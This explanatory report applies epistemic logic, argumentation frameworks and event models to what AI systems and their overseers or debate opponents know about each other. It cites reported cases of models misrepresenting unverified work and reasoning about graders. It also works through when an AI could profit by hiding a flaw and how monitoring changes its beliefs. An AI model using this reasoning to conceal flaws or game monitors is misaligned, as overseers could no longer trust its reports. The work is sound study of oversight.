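# How AI systems model what overseers and debate opponents know

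## The problem and the notions it needs

An AI system and the person supervising it each have information the other lacks. The system may have noticed an error that the person missed, and the person may have run a check that the system could not see. Each therefore acts partly on a guess about what the other knows, and at times on a guess about the other's guesses. A belief about what another agent believes or knows is a *higher-order belief*. Logic and game theory have formal tools for such beliefs, and some AI safety researchers now use them, partly because these beliefs matter when testing AI systems. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a test remains a guide to behaviour in deployment only if the testers allow for a system that understands its circumstances and reasons strategically about them.

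In this report, an AI system knows a fact if the fact is true and the system holds the information in a form that can guide its behavior. This definition leaves open whether anything more goes on inside the system.

### Overseers and opponents

The *overseer* is the person or system that evaluates an AI system and decides what to do with it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example of how an AI system's best policy can depend on what it thinks its overseer can see. MAIDs are multi-agent influence diagrams, a graphical notation for games. In the example, an AI agent has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities with probability 0.9. It reports one level or the other, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The agent gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an agent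 that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that lied, and 0 for not deploying. The human observes the capability level directly, so lying gains the agent nothing and its best policy is to tell the truth.

But suppose the agent mistakes the exercise for a test of dangerous capabilities, in which the human learns the agent's level only from its report and wants to deploy weak agents (worth 1 to her) but not strong ones (worth −5). In that game, the agent can always report "low". Deploying after such a report is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the human, compared with 0 for refusing, so the agent expects her to deploy. In reality, when a highly capable agent reports "low", the human sees that it is lying and refuses to deploy it. The agent wanted to be deployed all along, but it was wrong about what the human could see and what kind of agent she wanted.

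Here the human knows everything relevant and the agent is confused, but often each side has seen something the other has not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this as a repeated game. In each round the AI either acts on its own or asks. If it asks, the human either trusts its proposed action or steps in, and may correct it. When a request for help is a credible signal, the human learns something from it about the AI's private information and uses that in her correction. The AI learns about the human's private information mainly from her corrections, so it loses that source if it never asks.

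The second setting is AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for questions where the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for a person to find unaided. Two AI systems see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements for or against the answers. An overseer, here called the *judge*, then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and one side's win is the other's loss. The judge's verdict determines the reward, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recommends treating the judge as part of the rules of the game, with only the two debaters as players. Each debater is the other's *opponent*.

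Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Whether Bali is a good opening for Bob depends on what Alice knows. If she doesn't know about the passport problem, Bali wins immediately. If she does, it wins only because Bob knows about the expedited service, and only if Alice has no reply to that. Irving and colleagues are interested in what fully trained debaters would do, and assume that both use the best arguments available.

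Actual debaters may have to choose their arguments without knowing which ones the other side could still make. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, study games in which the players see every move but not the arguments their opponent has yet to use. In their opening example, an accuser has found a suspect's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the suspect says that somebody stole the card. The accuser then claims that only the suspect was near the scene, and the suspect answers that he was at facility A. The accuser points out that facility A lets nobody in without an ID card. Each of the suspect's statements was a sensible reply to the charge before it, but the second contradicted the first, because he would have needed his card to enter. Whether the alibi was worth offering depended on whether the accuser knew the entry rule, which the suspect could not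 know.

Saying more can help or hurt a debater. In one small example from Governatori and colleagues, a player who adds a second line of proof gives the opponent the premise missing from a rebuttal; in another, the extra statement blocks the rebuttal and wins the game. In these games, an argument that a player has stated becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The arguments a player keeps back are private, and the other players don't even know that she has them.

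### A report with a flaw

For example, an AI system might submit a flawed report to its overseer. The AI knows that the report has a flaw (fact *b*) but does not know whether the overseer has found the flaw.

Cases roughly like this do occur. In its 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes how GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to present an equation as computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When challenged, the model found that the script had simply assigned the known target value. The word "knew" comes from a summary by OpenAI's misalignment monitor and is an interpretation of the model's conduct. OpenAI adds that the absolute rates of such behaviour are low.

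A 2026 forum post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports one user's experience, mostly with Anthropic's models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on work that is hard to check. The models would often "downplay or fail to mention problems". When the user asked whether a model had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, which suggests that the information was available to it in some form. The models also tended to make excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, but responded far better when a human user even hinted at one. The post's guess is that this behavior comes from a jumble of habits that training rewarded, rather than from a calculation about who can be fooled. A system can behave as though it had a model of its overseer without having much of one. Sometimes, though, a model reasons explicitly about how someone will grade, reward or monitor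 it, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". OpenAI reports finding such reasoning in the written-out thoughts of GPT-5.6 Sol on some evaluation and training tasks.

In the illustration, "What does the overseer know?" combines several questions that need separate answers. They are sorted below by *nesting depth*, the number of knowledge or belief operators ("the overseer knows that", "the AI believes that") stacked in a statement.

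| Question | Statement at issue | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a flaw? | b | 0 |
| Does the overseer know of it? | the overseer knows b | 1 |
| Does the overseer know that the AI knows? | the overseer knows that the AI knows b | 2 |
| Does the AI know what the overseer suspects? | the AI knows that the overseer suspects b | 2 |
| The same, where the suspicion is of concealment | the AI knows that the overseer suspects that the AI knows b | 3 |

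The last two rows are two readings of one question, since an overseer may suspect only that something is wrong with the report, or may suspect that the AI is withholding a problem it has seen. The first three questions depend on each other in one direction only. If the overseer knows that the AI knows b, then b is true, because nobody can know a falsehood, and an overseer who draws that inference also knows b. The reverse inferences don't hold. For example, an overseer can find the flaw but attribute it to an honest mistake, and so not know that the AI knows b.

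Does the AI need to care about anything beyond the second question? Some invented numbers show why it might. Suppose the AI cares only about how the overseer receives the report. If it discloses the flaw, it gets 0.6 whatever the overseer already knew. If it stays silent and the overseer has found nothing, it gets 1. If it stays silent and the overseer has found the flaw but thinks the AI missed it, the AI gets 0.5, and if the overseer also knows that the AI knew, it gets 0. Let p be the AI's probability that the overseer has found the flaw, and q its probability that an overseer who has found it also knows that the AI knew. The expected value of silence is then

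(1 − p) + 0.5 × p × (1 − q).

If the chance p that the overseer has found the flaw is held at 0.6, the AI's best choice depends on q. Silence is worth 0.7 when q = 0, so the AI does better to say nothing, but 0.4 when q = 1, so it does better to disclose. To estimate q, the AI needs a belief about what the overseer knows about the AI's own knowledge, which is nesting depth three.

Much of the formal work on argument and uncertainty concerns a simpler case, *single-level uncertainty*, which is one agent's uncertainty over a set of alternatives, none of which contains anyone's beliefs about anyone else. A reader who wonders whether the report has a flaw has single-level uncertainty, and so does an AI that wonders only whether the overseer has found the flaw. The sentence "the AI knows that the overseer knows b" has depth two, but the overseer's knowledge in it is about the report, so a modeller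 can treat "found" and "not found" as two plain states of the world and attach a probability to each, as p does. With q, the alternatives differ in what the overseer believes about the AI, so the uncertainty is no longer single-level. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (2018) makes a related distinction between a person reasoning alone, who may be unsure how strongly to believe an argument, and a participant in a dialogue, who may also be unsure what the other participants believe.

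### Arguments that attack each other

To work out what follows when an overseer has or lacks an argument, we need a rule for deciding which arguments survive attack. The standard starting point is Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which defines an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments together with a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. This is a directed graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. The arguments have no inner structure at this level, so only their place in the graph matters.

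Extend the illustration to three arguments:

- a: the report's conclusion stands.
- b: the report has a flaw, so its conclusion does not stand.
- c: the conclusion does not depend on the flawed step.

Argument c attacks b, and b attacks a. The letter b now names both an argument and the fact it cites, which is a flaw in the report. Argument c may defeat the argument even though the flaw remains in the report.

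An *extension* is a set of arguments that can be accepted together under a stated rule. Dung's rules use two ideas. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if S defends it, meaning that S attacks every attacker of that argument. The *grounded extension* is the least set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. In a finite graph, we can find it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with the set of all arguments it defends, until nothing changes. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

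With all three arguments present, the empty set defends only c, which has no attackers. The set {c} defends c and also a, because c attacks a's only attacker, b. The set {a, c} defends nothing further, since no argument attacks c and so none can defend b. The grounded extension is therefore {a, c}. Under the stable rule, c must be in because no argument attacks it, b must be out because c attacks it, and a must be in because its only attacker is out. So {a, c} is also the only stable extension, and the conclusion holds under both rules.

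If c is removed, b has no attacker, so the empty set defends it, but {b} does not defend a. The grounded extension and the only stable extension are both {b}, so the conclusion is no longer accepted.

The two rules agree on this chain but can differ in other cases, and the grounded rule is the more cautious of the two. If there are only two arguments and they attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, while each argument alone forms a stable extension. If the only argument attacks itself, the grounded extension is empty and there is no stable extension.

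Suppose the overseer applies the grounded rule to whatever arguments the overseer happens to have.

| Arguments the overseer has | Grounded extension | Does the conclusion stand? |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a} | yes |
| a, b | {b} | no |
| a, b, c | {a, c} | yes |

An AI that holds c and wants the report accepted would like to know which row it is in. In the second row, it should present c. In the first row, the report is safe as it is, and saying that the conclusion does not depend on a certain step would draw the overseer's attention to that step. If the AI is unsure only about which of these rows is the actual one, its uncertainty is single-level. Incomplete argumentation frameworks can express this kind of uncertainty by marking some arguments or attacks as uncertain.

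A Dung graph has no node for the overseer's suspicion that the AI already knows about the flaw, because the suspicion isn't an argument. Epistemic logic can represent it with possible-worlds models, which list the situations that might be actual and, for each agent, which of them that agent cannot tell apart. A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes a project that combines the two formalisms, using epistemic logic for arbitrarily nested beliefs and Dung's graphs for the arguments. The two don't fit together directly, because people believe sentences, and the nodes of a Dung graph are arguments with no sentences inside them. The project connects them through a notion of awareness.

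## Knowledge about knowledge in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. In its standard method, which comes from Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a man walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every situation he considers possible, so he knows it is sunny there. It is raining in London in only some of those situations, so he doesn't know whether it is raining there. A reliable report from London would rule out some of these situations, and he would know more.

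A *possible-worlds model* makes this exact. It consists of

- a non-empty set of worlds,
- for each agent i, a relation Rᵢ between worlds, where w Rᵢ v means that agent i, at world w, considers world v possible,
- a list, for each world, of the basic facts that are true there.

The statement "agent i knows p", written Kᵢp, is true at world w if and only if p is true at every world v such that w Rᵢ v. Since p may itself be a statement about what somebody knows, the same condition covers nested knowledge.

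For knowledge, the relation is usually an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (every world is possible from itself), symmetric (if v is possible from w, then w is possible from v), and transitive (if v is possible from w and u from v, then u is possible from w). Such a relation sorts the worlds into cells, and an agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. Fagin and colleagues point out that the relation takes this form whenever an agent's information alone determines which worlds it considers possible. Two worlds then share a cell if the agent has the same information in both.

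### The flawed report in three worlds

The flawed report needs three worlds:

- w1: the report has a flaw, and the overseer has found it.
- w2: the report has a flaw, and the overseer has not found it.
- w3: the report has no flaw.

The AI can see whether there is a flaw but not whether the overseer has found one, so its cells are {w1, w2} and {w3}. An overseer who has found nothing can't tell a hidden flaw from a sound report, so the overseer's cells are {w1} and {w2, w3}. Fagin and colleagues use the same structure, with different labels, as their first example, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019).

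Suppose that w1 is the actual world. Four statements about it can be checked one at a time.

*The AI knows b.* At w1 the AI considers w1 and w2 possible, and b is true at both. The statement is true.

*The AI does not know whether the overseer knows b.* At w1, the overseer considers only w1 possible and so knows b. At w2, the overseer also considers w3 possible, where b is false, and so does not know b. The AI considers both w1 and w2 possible, and the overseer knows b at only one of them, so the statement is true.

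The statement *the overseer knows that the AI knows b* is true because the overseer considers only w1 possible, and the AI knows b at w1.

*The AI does not know that the overseer knows that the AI knows b.* This is true. For it to be false, the overseer would have to know, at both w1 and w2, that the AI knows b. But at w2 the overseer considers w3 possible, and at w3 the AI does not know b because there is no flaw.

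At w1, neither agent considers w3 possible, since both know that there is a flaw. The model must still include w3, because the AI considers it possible that the overseer considers w3 possible. Worlds w1 and w2 cannot be merged, although the report is equally flawed in both, because they differ in what the overseer knows. If w1 were deleted, no world would remain in which the overseer knows b.

### Why three worlds settle every level

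The relations determine every fact about who knows what, however deeply nested, so a modeller doesn't have to specify infinitely many facts separately. Each statement about this example is true at some set of the three worlds. Putting "the AI knows that" before a statement keeps only the worlds in that set whose whole AI cell lies inside it. "The overseer knows that" does the same with the overseer's cells.

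| Statement | Worlds where it is true |
|---|---|
| b | w1, w2 |
| the AI knows b | w1, w2 |
| the overseer knows b | w1 |
| the AI knows that the overseer knows b | none |
| the overseer knows that the AI knows b | w1 |
| the AI knows that the overseer knows that the AI knows b | none |

Three worlds have only eight subsets, so the infinitely many statements that can be built from b fall into at most eight groups. Applying "knows that" operators to b, however many times, produces only the three sets in the table. If a string of these operators has "the overseer knows" somewhere inside "the AI knows", the resulting statement is false at every world, and adding more of these operators in front keeps it false.

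This works for a given model, but no single model size is enough for every situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for any finite number of worlds, some statement about higher-order knowledge requires more. For example, suppose that everyone knows b, everyone knows that everyone knows b, and so on for k levels but not k + 1. Then the nearest world without the flaw is k + 1 steps from the actual one, where each step moves to a world that some agent considers possible. The shortest route there includes k + 2 different worlds, counting the actual one. In the flawed report example, k is 1, which gives the three worlds above.

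### What the group knows

Both agents know b at w1, but b is not common knowledge there. Fagin and colleagues prove that a fact is common knowledge at a world if and only if it is true at every world reachable in any number of steps, using any agent's relation at each step. This means we can test for common knowledge by searching a graph instead of checking an infinite list of conditions. From w1 the AI's relation leads to w2, and from w2 the overseer's relation leads to w3, where b is false.

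*Distributed knowledge* is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. A world remains possible for the group only if every member considers it possible, so we intersect their cells. At w2 the AI's cell is {w1, w2} and the overseer's is {w2, w3}, which leaves only w2. It is therefore distributed knowledge at w2 that the report has a flaw the overseer hasn't found. Neither knows this alone, because the AI doesn't know whether the overseer found the flaw and the overseer doesn't know whether there is one. Distributed knowledge concerns the situation before anyone speaks. If the AI told the overseer about the flaw, it would no longer be one the overseer hadn't found. At w1 the overseer already knows which world is actual, so pooling adds nothing to what the overseer knows.

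At every world in the three-world model, it is also common knowledge that the AI knows whether the report has a flaw. The AI knows b at w1 and w2, and knows that b is false at w3. This follows from the modeller's choice of worlds, not from anything the agents discovered, and it excludes a case that mattered earlier, in which the overseer finds the flaw and takes it for an honest mistake.

Five worlds are enough to include that case.

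| World | Flaw? | Has the AI noticed it? | Overseer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | yes | yes | has found it and knows that the AI noticed |
| v2 | yes | yes | has found it, cannot tell whether the AI noticed |
| v3 | yes | yes | has found nothing |
| v4 | yes | no | has found it, cannot tell whether the AI noticed |
| v5 | no | – | has found nothing |

The AI's cells are {v1, v2, v3} and {v4, v5}, and the overseer's are {v1}, {v2, v4} and {v3, v5}. At v2 the overseer knows b but does not know that the AI knows it. In the earlier numerical example, q was the AI's probability that an overseer who has found the flaw also knows that the AI knew. Here, q is the probability the AI assigns to v1 given that the actual world is v1 or v2. The three-world model has no counterpart to v2, so it in effect fixes q at 1. A possible-worlds model can represent both possibilities, but probabilities must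 be added to show how likely the AI considers each one.

### The axioms, and belief as opposed to knowledge

The properties of the relations correspond to general principles about knowledge, which logicians write as axioms. In the table, K stands for "the agent knows that", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then".

| Axiom | Formula | Property of the relation | What it requires of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
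| K | if Kp and K(p → q), then Kq | none: it holds for every relation | it knows whatever follows from two things it knows |
| T | Kp → p | reflexive | it knows only truths |
| 4 | Kp → KKp | transitive | if it knows something, it knows that it knows it |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Euclidean: any two worlds possible from w are possible from each other | if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't |
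| D | ¬K(contradiction) | serial: at least one world is possible from each world | it never accepts a contradiction |

The system S5 for knowledge consists of axioms K, T, 4 and 5. The system KD45 for belief consists of K, D, 4 and 5, with "believes" in place of "knows". Both also have a rule by which the agent knows, or believes, everything that the system can prove. In S5, axiom 4 follows from the others, but textbooks often list it anyway.

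Few philosophers reject T, but both introspection axioms, 4 and 5, have critics. Hintikka accepted 4, but Timothy Williamson argues against it for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Someone who looks over a large dataset may know that it contains more than 500 bad rows without being in a position to know that they know it, because their estimate could easily have been a little off. Hintikka rejected 5 because he held that the relation is not symmetric. A state in which I have learned more is compatible with what I know now, but my present ignorance is not compatible with what I would know in that later state.

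Axiom 5 also fits a human overseer worst. At w2 the overseer has not found the flaw, and by axiom 5 knows this and treats the soundness of the report as an open question. A real overseer may never have thought of that kind of flaw. Nothing guarantees that a trained AI system meets either condition. Fagin and colleagues reply that there is no one true notion of knowledge and that the right axioms depend on the application. They find S5 suitable for many of their applications, where "the agent knows p" means that p follows from the agent's information.

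Belief, unlike knowledge, can be false. In S5 an agent always considers the actual world possible, so it can be unsure but never wrong. S5 therefore cannot represent the AI agent in the earlier example from Foxabbott and colleagues, which mistook one kind of test for another. KD45 drops T, so an agent's beliefs may exclude the actual world. Suppose, for instance, that at v2 the overseer is convinced that the AI missed the flaw. To represent this, a modeller adds a second relation for the overseer's beliefs, which leads from both v2 and v4 only to v4. At v2 the overseer then wrongly believes that the AI made an honest mistake.

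If we combine S5 knowledge with KD45 belief and add that agents believe whatever they know, nobody can mistakenly believe that they know something, although people who sign off on flawed reports often do. Suppose an overseer believes that she knows the report is sound, but she doesn't know it. By axiom 5 she knows that she doesn't know it, so she also believes that she doesn't. She would then believe both that she knows and that she doesn't, which D rules out. If we also add that whoever believes something believes that they know it, belief and knowledge become the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Wiebe van der Hoek that giving up any one of four principles prevents this collapse: axiom 5 for knowledge, D for belief, and the two that link knowledge to belief. The last of these fails in the five-world example, where the overseer at v2 believes that the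 AI missed the flaw but does not believe that she knows it.

### How hard the reasoning is

Checking whether a statement is true in a given model takes little computation. A program can start with the innermost part of the statement, mark the worlds where that part is true, and work outwards, as in the table of truth sets above. The running time grows roughly with the length of the statement multiplied by the size of the model.

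*Satisfiability* is the harder problem of deciding whether a statement is true at some world of some model. An engineer would have to solve it to check whether a list of assumptions about what an AI and its overseer know about each other is consistent. The standard results come from Halpern and Moses's *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (1992).

For S5 with one agent, satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is in ordinary propositional logic. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Adding knowledge doesn't put the problem in a harder class because, with a single agent, we can assume that the agent considers the same worlds possible in every world of the model. Nested statements about its own knowledge are then equivalent to statements without nesting, and a satisfiable statement always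 has a model with no more worlds than the statement has symbols.

With two or more agents, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but the known methods can take exponential time. Agents' views of each other can branch at every level of nesting, so a short statement may be satisfiable only in a very large model. Adding distributed knowledge leaves the problem PSPACE-complete. Adding common knowledge makes it EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. The same pattern holds for KD45.

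Halpern and Moses stress how much these results depend on the choice of axioms. Dropping axiom 5 from S5, for example, gives a system called S4, which describes a less idealised agent. This agent is harder to reason about, since satisfiability for S4 is PSPACE-complete even with one agent. All of these are worst-case results about arbitrary statements, and they don't make the flawed report hard to analyse. They matter more to anyone who hopes to write down general assumptions about two systems that model each other and have a program work out what follows.

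### Agents who know too much

The main objection to epistemic logic is that its agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know every consequence of what they know. Suppose q is true in every world where p is true. If an agent knows p, then p is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so q is too, and the agent knows q. This holds for any accessibility relation, so replacing S5 with a weaker system doesn't help. Hintikka saw the difficulty and wrote early in his book that we can't infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since the person "may fail to see that p entails q".

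This is a serious defect in a model of AI debate. Suppose an overseer has read two files, one showing that a training script loads a certain dataset and the other showing that the dataset contains the test questions. Together they imply that the reported test score is worthless. In a possible-worlds model, an overseer who knows what is in both files also knows this, so a debater who pointed it out would tell her nothing new. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate for flaws that a person would not find unaided, and many of those follow from facts the person already knows. The model is equally unrealistic about opponents, because a debater who knows all the premises of a rebuttal automatically knows the rebuttal. A debater therefore can't hope that the other side will fail to put the premises together.

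The three-world model avoids the problem only because its flaw is that the overseer at w2 lacks a piece of information, such as the output of a script that nobody has run. The model handles missing information well, but it cannot represent an inference that someone failed to make.

One reply is to reinterpret "knows" so that Kp means p is implicit in the agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Hintikka first answered this way, and it requires no change to the formal theory. But what a debater will say, or a judge will decide, depends on what they have worked out, and the theory doesn't describe that under this interpretation.

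Hintikka later proposed letting agents consider *impossible worlds*, in which contradictions can be true. Someone who hasn't noticed that p entails q may regard a world where p is true and q is false as possible. This blocks omniscience and allows for agents who are confused about logic. But if any impossible world is allowed, no principle about knowledge holds, not even that someone who knows "p and q" knows p. The modeller therefore has to decide which impossibilities each agent might overlook, with little guidance from the logic.

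The best-known reply is *awareness logic*, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1987. It gives each agent, at each world, an awareness set, which contains the statements the agent is aware of. An agent *implicitly* knows p if p is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and *explicitly* knows p if p is also in its awareness set. The overseer with the two files implicitly knows that the test score is worthless. If that statement isn't in her awareness set, she doesn't explicitly know it, even though she explicitly knows both of the facts from which it follows. The logic can also represent the AI's uncertainty about her awareness. Two worlds can have the same files and the same flaw but differ in whether the statement is in her awareness set, and the AI cannot tell which of them is actual.

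The drawback is that the modeller has to specify the awareness sets. The basic version of the logic puts no constraints on them, so an agent may be aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p". A modeller can rule this out by adding conditions, but each one restores some omniscience. If the awareness sets contain every consequence of their members, the agent is again aware of everything that follows from what it explicitly knows. Awareness also can only limit what an agent explicitly knows. An agent may fail to draw a valid conclusion, but it never draws an invalid one, because it implicitly knows everything it explicitly knows. Modelling a debater who can be persuaded by a fallacy therefore requires a different approach.

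The awareness sets become less arbitrary if they contain arguments instead of bare statements. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *An Awareness Epistemic Framework for Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics*, do this for a single agent with KD45 beliefs. Their agent can be aware of a silly argument without accepting it. It has a "deductive-explicit belief" in a conclusion if it is aware of an argument for that conclusion that uses only deductively valid steps, and it implicitly believes all the premises. The overseer with the two files would not have such a belief that the score is worthless until she had an argument leading from the files to that conclusion. A debater could supply that argument. The agent is still logically omniscient in its implicit beliefs. Since the logic has only one agent, it also cannot express the AI's uncertainty about which arguments the overseer already has.

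## How messages change what each side knows about the other

A possible-worlds model describes a single moment. If the AI discloses the flaw or the overseer opens a log, a modeller could build a new model by hand, but would have to work out all the nested knowledge again. Dynamic epistemic logic provides rules for computing the new model from the old one and a description of what happened.

### Public announcements

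The simplest event is a *public announcement*, a true statement that everyone hears and believes, with everyone aware that the others do too. It deletes every world where the statement is false. The remaining worlds keep their facts and the relations between them. Logicians write [F!]G for "after a public announcement of F, G is true". If F is true at a world, we check [F!]G there by deleting the worlds where F is false and seeing whether G is then true at that world. If F is false there, nobody can truthfully announce it, so [F!]G counts as true by default.

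In the three-world model, the report has a flaw at w1 and w2 but not at w3, and the overseer has found it only at w1. Suppose w2 is the actual world and somebody announces b, that the report has a flaw. This deletes w3, which was the only other world the overseer considered possible, so she now knows b. The AI still can't tell w1 from w2, so it doesn't know whether she had found the flaw before the announcement, but she now knows b at both worlds. No path now leads from w2 to a world without a flaw, so b is common knowledge.

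Suppose the overseer instead truthfully says at w2 that she hasn't found a flaw. Her statement is false only at w1, so it rules out w1. She learns nothing, because she already knew that w1 wasn't actual. But the AI had considered both w1 and w2 possible, and with only w2 left, it now knows that she has missed the flaw. An overseer who reports her progress may therefore reveal to the AI that it can safely keep quiet. In the earlier numerical example, her statement lowers p to 0 and raises the value of silence to 1, compared with 0.6 for disclosure.

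What a listener learns from an announcement also depends on who makes it. In the standard logic, the speaker is outside the model. In *Multi-Agent Abstract Argumentation Frameworks With Incomplete Knowledge of Attacks* (Herzig and Yuste Ginel, 2021), agents tell each other which arguments attack which, and an agent's statement of F is treated as an announcement that the agent knows F. At v2 in the five-world model, the overseer has found the flaw but also considers v4 possible, where the AI missed it. If a third party announces b, both worlds remain possible and she still can't tell whether the AI had noticed the flaw. If the AI itself reports the flaw, the announcement is "the AI knows b", which is false at v4, so she learns that the AI had noticed. An AI that expects blame for having known would therefore prefer the third party's announcement to its own.

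All this assumes that listeners believe what they hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) points out that an agent who believes p and then hears a public announcement of not-p is left with no possible worlds, and so believes every statement, including contradictions. Later versions of the logic add belief revision, which lets a listener change her mind or distrust the source. A simpler fix in a model of debate is to announce that the debater *said* p. Everyone can see that this is true, and the judge can still doubt p.

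### A statement that becomes false when somebody makes it

Suppose somebody tells the overseer at w2, "There is a flaw and you do not know it." This is true only at w2, so the announcement deletes w1 and w3. The overseer then knows b, so the second half of the sentence is now false.

Sentences of this form are called Moore sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a statement *successful* if it is always true after its announcement. A plain fact such as b is successful, and any successful statement becomes common knowledge once somebody announces it. The Moore sentence is unsuccessful, and no message could get the overseer to know it. She would have to know both b and that she doesn't know b, which is impossible because knowing b makes the second part false. She can learn only that the sentence was true before the announcement.

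In the three-world model, the AI doesn't know enough to say it either, because at w2 it can't rule out that the overseer has found the flaw. The speaker needs both the AI's information and the overseer's.

### Messages that only some agents observe

Deleting worlds works only for events that everybody witnesses. To represent other events, Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced *event models* in 1998. An event model looks like a possible-worlds model with events in place of worlds. For each agent, a relation specifies which events the agent considers possible when a given event occurs. Each event also has a *precondition*, a statement that must be true for the event to occur.

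Suppose that there are two worlds, "flawed" and "sound". The AI can tell them apart and the overseer can't. A log shows whether the report has a flaw, and the overseer may or may not open it. This gives three events:

- *sees flaw*: she opens the log and sees the flaw. The precondition is b.
- *sees none*: she opens the log and sees that there is no flaw. The precondition is not-b.
- *unread*: she doesn't open the log. This can happen at either world.

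The overseer can tell all three events apart. The AI gets no signal about the log and cannot tell any of them apart.

The *product update* combines the two models by pairing each world with each event whose precondition is true there. Each pair keeps the facts of its world. An agent in one pair considers a second pair possible if it considers the second world possible from the first world and the second event possible from the first event. Two worlds and three events make six pairs, and the preconditions exclude two of them.

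| New world | What the overseer considers possible | What the AI considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| flawed, sees flaw | only this world | flawed, sees flaw; flawed, unread |
| flawed, unread | flawed, unread; sound, unread | flawed, sees flaw; flawed, unread |
| sound, unread | flawed, unread; sound, unread | sound, unread; sound, sees none |
| sound, sees none | only this world | sound, unread; sound, sees none |

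The top three rows are the worlds w1, w2 and w3, with the same relations as before. The bottom row is a case missing from the three-world model, in which the overseer has checked the report and knows it is sound.

Suppose the report is flawed. Before the event, the AI knew that the overseer did not know b (depth two) and that she did not know that the AI knew b (depth three). If she reads the log, the AI loses both pieces of knowledge, because it can't tell "flawed, sees flaw" from "flawed, unread". In the first world she knows b and knows that the AI knows it, and in the second she knows neither.

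The AI loses the same knowledge even if she never opens the log, because it considers the same two worlds possible either way. An unread log can therefore affect the AI's decision as much as one that was read, if the AI thinks somebody might have read it.

A modeller can describe different kinds of monitoring by changing only the AI's relation between the events. The table shows the result when the report is flawed and the overseer has read the log.

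| What the AI notices | Events the AI considers possible | What the AI then thinks |
|---|---|---|
| It sees her open the log, but not what she reads | sees flaw; sees none | It knows that she knows b, and b is common knowledge |
| It can't see whether she opens the log | all three | It doesn't know whether she knows b |
| It has no idea that she could open a log | unread | It wrongly believes that she doesn't know b |

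In the top row, the AI can work out what she read because it already knows there is a flaw. The bottom row describes covert monitoring, where the AI's view must be modeled as belief instead of knowledge because the AI rules out the event that actually occurs. If the AI considers it even possible that somebody reads its logs, the middle row applies instead.

Event models make the reasoning harder. With public announcements alone, a program can quickly check whether a statement is true in a given model. Any statement about the effects of announcements can also be rewritten without mentioning them, unless it involves common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, checking a statement in a given model is PSPACE-complete with event models. An event model can copy a world several times, as happened to both worlds in the log example above, so a statement about a long series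 of events may refer to a very large model.

### When messages may get lost

A public announcement creates common knowledge in one step, but only because everyone is certain that everyone received it. The *coordinated attack problem*, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows what happens without that certainty. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

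General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. If the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends an acknowledgement. If that arrives too, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A got the acknowledgement. Each further acknowledgement that arrives adds another level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that the generals never reach common knowledge this way.

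We can count the levels by replacing the generals with an AI that reports a flaw over an unreliable channel, with each side acknowledging every message it receives. After one delivery, both sides know b. After two, both also know that both know b. In general, n deliveries produce n levels of "everyone knows" and no more, because whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived. In the possible-worlds model, each delivery moves the world without a flaw one step further away, but a path to it always remains.

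Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that no cleverer scheme of messages would work. Under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Halpern and Moses also prove, as *Common knowledge revisited* recounts, that if delivery isn't guaranteed, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without it. Since the generals start with no plan to attack, they never attack under a correct protocol.

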